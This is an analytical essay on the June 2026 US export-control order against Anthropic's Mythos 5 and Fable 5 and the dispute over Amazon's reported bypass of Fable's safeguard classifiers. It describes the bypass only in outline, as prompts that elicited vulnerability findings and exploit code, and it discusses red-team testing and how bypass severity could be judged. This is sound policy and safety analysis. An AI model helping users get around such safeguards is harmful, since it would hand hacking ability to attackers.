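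Time is another constraint. Rosen and O'Brien's colleague Theo Bearman noted that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short periods companies allow them. If an assessor spent 10 of the 30 days reviewing each model, the government would have only 20 left for its own tests. It would make more sense for the assessor to examine the benchmark before the NSA uses it and recheck a sample of decisions afterward.

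The article also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners, which the order doesn't give. A bank or power company that gets early access to a covered model can repair its systems weeks before others know what to look for. Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the tests, and would let rejected companies check whether the government had applied the same rules to everyone.

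## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic then withdrew both from all users. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30. It published no analysis on either date, so most of what outsiders know about its reasons comes from Anthropic, unnamed officials and a post on social media.

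### Mythos and the Pentagon contract

Anthropic announced the first version of Mythos in April. Because the model was good at hacking, the company gave it only to selected organizations, which could fix their systems before attackers had anything similar. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) concedes that this limited release, called Project Glasswing, may have been right for the first model of its kind, but warns that it set a dangerous precedent.

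Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. It had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 and wanted assurances that the military would not use the models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. When the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk" on March 3, the first time an American company had received the label. The designation restricted the use of Anthropic's models by the military and by contractors doing Pentagon work.

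Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found the designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, based on an "empty invocation of national security". In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute, two to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a technology trade association's critique, explains that the law covers anyone who might "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority held that this requires no bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms of use.

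On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

### From release to withdrawal

By early June the White House and Anthropic were also arguing about who could use Mythos. Financial News (2026), relaying a Washington Post story, reports that the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations. Anthropic then disclosed that it had given access to about 50 more, but did not name them for several days. Officials were also alarmed that the users included a South Korean telephone company with suspected ties to China. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* identifies the company as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. Anthropic cut off the company's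 access as soon as the White House asked.

On June 9 Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to an older, weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered all existing safeguards insufficient for such a model.

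Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials that the company's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) collects accounts of what followed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials in several calls that the bypass was narrow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Amodei that this was a bad decision. A person familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model.

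The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government had never before used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model in wide public use.

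On June 26 the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

### What each side offered as evidence

The fullest official explanation came from David Sacks, a White House adviser, who wrote on X that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the bypass, that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to the company denied this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying the first call contained no details, only the demand to take Fable down. Both accounts could be partly true if Amodei was willing to investigate but not to withdraw the model that evening.

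Albergotti (2026) reported another explanation in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A person familiar with the matter said officials acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear which group or how the White House had learned of it, and Anthropic said officials had not raised the matter in their talks about the bypass and the controls.

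A way around Fable 5's safeguards could explain the restriction on Fable 5, but not the one on Mythos 5, which had few safeguards and went only to approved organizations. Worry about who those organizations were would explain the Mythos 5 restriction much better. Two White House officials told the Washington Post that the administration had been considering controls for several weeks, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. Amazon's warning probably determined when officials acted, but they had other reasons to act.

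Anthropic published more evidence, though all of it came from the company itself. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government had provided only "verbal evidence" and that the vulnerabilities found were minor and already known. By June 30 the company had reviewed Amazon's report with the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic tried the same exploit task on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all eight succeeded.

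If that test was sound, the bypass had not yet given anyone a new ability. But officials worried about what else it might unlock. WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that after talks on June 15, they still thought users could get past some of Fable's safeguards and reach the stronger hacking abilities of Mythos. Showing that weaker models can do an easy task does not answer that concern. To test it, someone would have to try the same technique on tasks that only Mythos can do.

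Many independent specialists sided with Anthropic. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, dozens of practitioners called the controls misguided and said the reported bypasses showed no unique hacking ability.

### What the government tested and what changed

No public account describes a government test of the bypass before the order, which came about a day after Jassy's warning. But government testers had examined Fable before its release. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organizations and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards and found no "universal" bypass, meaning one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

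After the order, CAISI examined both the original safeguards and an improved version. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If they were right about the original version, the order looks hard to justify. But this is Anthropic's summary of a favorable judgment on its own product, and CAISI has published neither its results nor the standard it used.

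Before the government lifted the controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. If the classifier missed 1 percent of attempts, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests from programmers.

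Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses of those safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Lutnick kept the option of restoring the controls if the company broke its commitments.

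It is therefore unclear what persuaded the officials. A classifier trained against one technique should not have reassured them much about techniques nobody had found. If they were worried only about Amazon's technique, and it really gave users nothing new, there was little to fix. CAISI's tests may have changed their minds, or the officials may have wanted the promises more than the classifier.

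### Precaution, punishment or improvisation

The case for precaution is that Fable was Mythos behind safeguards, so a universal bypass would have given Mythos's hacking abilities to anyone with an account. Testers had not found one, but attack methods improve. CNAS (2026) notes that in February the UK institute developed a new way to attack closed models, which had been harder to break because outsiders can't see their internal parameters.

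Whether Amazon's finding justified a withdrawal depends on how often testers find minor bypasses in models without serious weaknesses. Suppose officials thought there was a 5 percent chance that Fable had a serious weakness, and that testers would quickly find a minor bypass in 90 percent of seriously weak models. Amazon's report would then raise the chance of a serious weakness to only about 7 percent if testers would also find a minor bypass in 60 percent of other models, but to 32 percent if they would find one in just 10 percent of them.

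Suppose also that a serious weakness would create a 2 percent chance each day of a $10 billion attack. Leaving Fable online would then cost an expected $15 million a day if the probability of such a weakness were 7 percent, and $64 million if it were 32 percent. If withdrawing Fable cost users and Anthropic $30 million a day, only the higher probability would justify withdrawing it. Anthropic's claim that every safeguard in the industry has narrow bypasses was therefore central to the dispute, and officials could have asked CAISI to check it.

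The form of the order doesn't fit this reading well, because an American criminal could use a bypass as easily as a foreign criminal could. Officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable, so they may have chosen export controls because they had no more suitable power. The order also took Mythos 5 away from people using it for defense. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union had negotiated for weeks to get access and lost it within days.

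The suspicion that officials were punishing Anthropic rests mainly on the Pentagon dispute. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) reports that Hegseth linked the two actions, calling his department's break with the company "the right move". Judge Lin later found that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company, which makes it easier to suspect the same motive in June.

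There is also good evidence against it. Sacks denied any connection. Hegseth's approval doesn't show he had any part in the decision, and the officials who did were not all hostile to the company. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) quotes a source who considered Bessent more reasonable about Anthropic than Hegseth was. The order left Anthropic's other models alone and lasted less than three weeks. In late June OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. But OpenAI was holding back a new product, while Anthropic had to withdraw one the public was already using.

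I think improvisation explains more of the record than punishment does. The agencies had not yet written their testing framework, so no agreed procedure existed when Jassy called. Bessent took the warning although the Treasury did not oversee AI testing. Lutnick signed the letter, and CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office held the technical meetings. Axios reported that the dispute had deepened a quarrel between Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who thought the Treasury had become too involved. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* adds that in January 2025 the administration had scrapped a Biden-era scheme for collecting companies' safety test results, which might have given officials something to consult.

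Officials who were improvising may still have been right to worry about Mythos. Some may also have enjoyed disciplining Anthropic. Without a written reason for the order, the officials could not show they would have treated another company the same way. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

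### Anthropic's own warnings

Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. On June 10, two days before the letter, Amodei published an essay that called Mythos the "emblematic example" of the danger AI models pose to national security and proposed mandatory testing by qualified outsiders. Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" for the order. Uren (2026), in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*, advised the company to stop talking about how dangerous its models were and to agree when officials asked it to reconsider its safeguards. According to Uren, Anthropic had already declined a request from officials to delay the release.

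This is persuasive as an explanation. Officials had learned much of what they knew about the danger from Anthropic, so they had some reason to distrust the company when it said this finding was harmless. A company that says its model can outperform nearly all human experts at hacking should expect a government to react strongly when someone gets past the safeguards.

It is less persuasive as a justification, because Anthropic had asked for tests under a clear legal process and got an order without published reasons. The advice to talk less about danger also doesn't make anyone safer. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) warn in *The Next Mythos Moments* that if governments act on whatever dangers they happen to hear about, a company that discovers its next model can help make biological weapons may hesitate to tell anyone. The lawsuits that cite companies' warnings give companies another reason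 to stay quiet.

### Amazon's mixed interests

Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sold access to its models, so the withdrawal hurt Amazon's business. But Amazon also develops competing models and wants the government to trust it as a supplier. There is no evidence that Jassy raised the alarm to damage Anthropic, and a partner that finds a flaw in a widely used model should report it.

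Rivalry gives AI companies a motive to find faults in one another's work, as it did the armed services. That is useful as long as somebody neutral checks what they report. In June, Amazon's chief executive telephoned the warning to cabinet officials. Nolan found it unclear whether Amazon had acted on its own or, as one source told Politico, the government had asked for its views on Fable. If officials did ask, their choice of which model to ask about also influenced whose faults they heard about.

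A better procedure would be to send such a report to CAISI, require the reporting company to state its interests, and run the same prompts on that company's models and its competitors' models. A malicious report would then be less useful, because it might expose the sender's models too.

### What a threshold or an independent test would have changed

An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not exceed Mythos's capability level, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. This amounted to a threshold, but companies learned of it from an anonymous remark after the order, and it applied to one company. If the government had published a capability threshold in May, Anthropic would have known it needed approval, and Fable might not have been released to the public without it.

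That would not have settled what to do about Amazon's finding, however. Mythos would have been above any sensible threshold, and testers had already examined the safeguards. Officials also needed a rule for how serious a bypass must be before they act. Anthropic says that neither the industry nor governments have one, and has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on four criteria, each of which leaves a question for an independent tester:

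| Criterion | What was known about Amazon's finding | What a tester could check |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over existing tools | None, by Anthropic's tests on eight models | Does the technique work on tasks that weaker models fail? |
| Breadth | Narrow, according to Anthropic | Does it work for other kinds of attack? |
| Ease of use in an attack | Amazon used a series of prompts | How much skill and how many attempts does it take? |
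| Ease of discovery | Amazon reported it two days after release | Have others found it or passed it on? |

The first check could have answered the officials' main concern fairly quickly. Suppose CAISI had chosen 60 hacking tasks that Mythos 5 can solve and weaker models cannot, and used Amazon's technique to try to get Fable to do each one. If the technique had failed on all 60, CAISI could have been 95 percent confident that it worked on fewer than 5 percent of such tasks. If it had succeeded on 20, Anthropic could hardly have called the finding minor. Officials could have restricted Fable for a few days while they waited for the result, which would have given them a reason to lift the order or keep it.

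Both sides could also abuse a severity scale. Companies that draft it would benefit from making it lenient, and the baseline set by existing tools rises with every release. The government could set the limit so low that any bypass counts. Anthropic says such a rule would stop nearly all new releases, since no company can prevent every bypass. Officials could then enforce the rule only against companies they disliked.

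An independent test would be harder to misuse, but CAISI was part of Lutnick's department, and he might not have welcomed a finding that the order was unnecessary. An outside laboratory could repeat the test if CAISI gave it the prompts in confidence. The department could then publish the scores for Fable and its competitors without the prompts, which would show whether it had accepted a similar weakness in another company's model.
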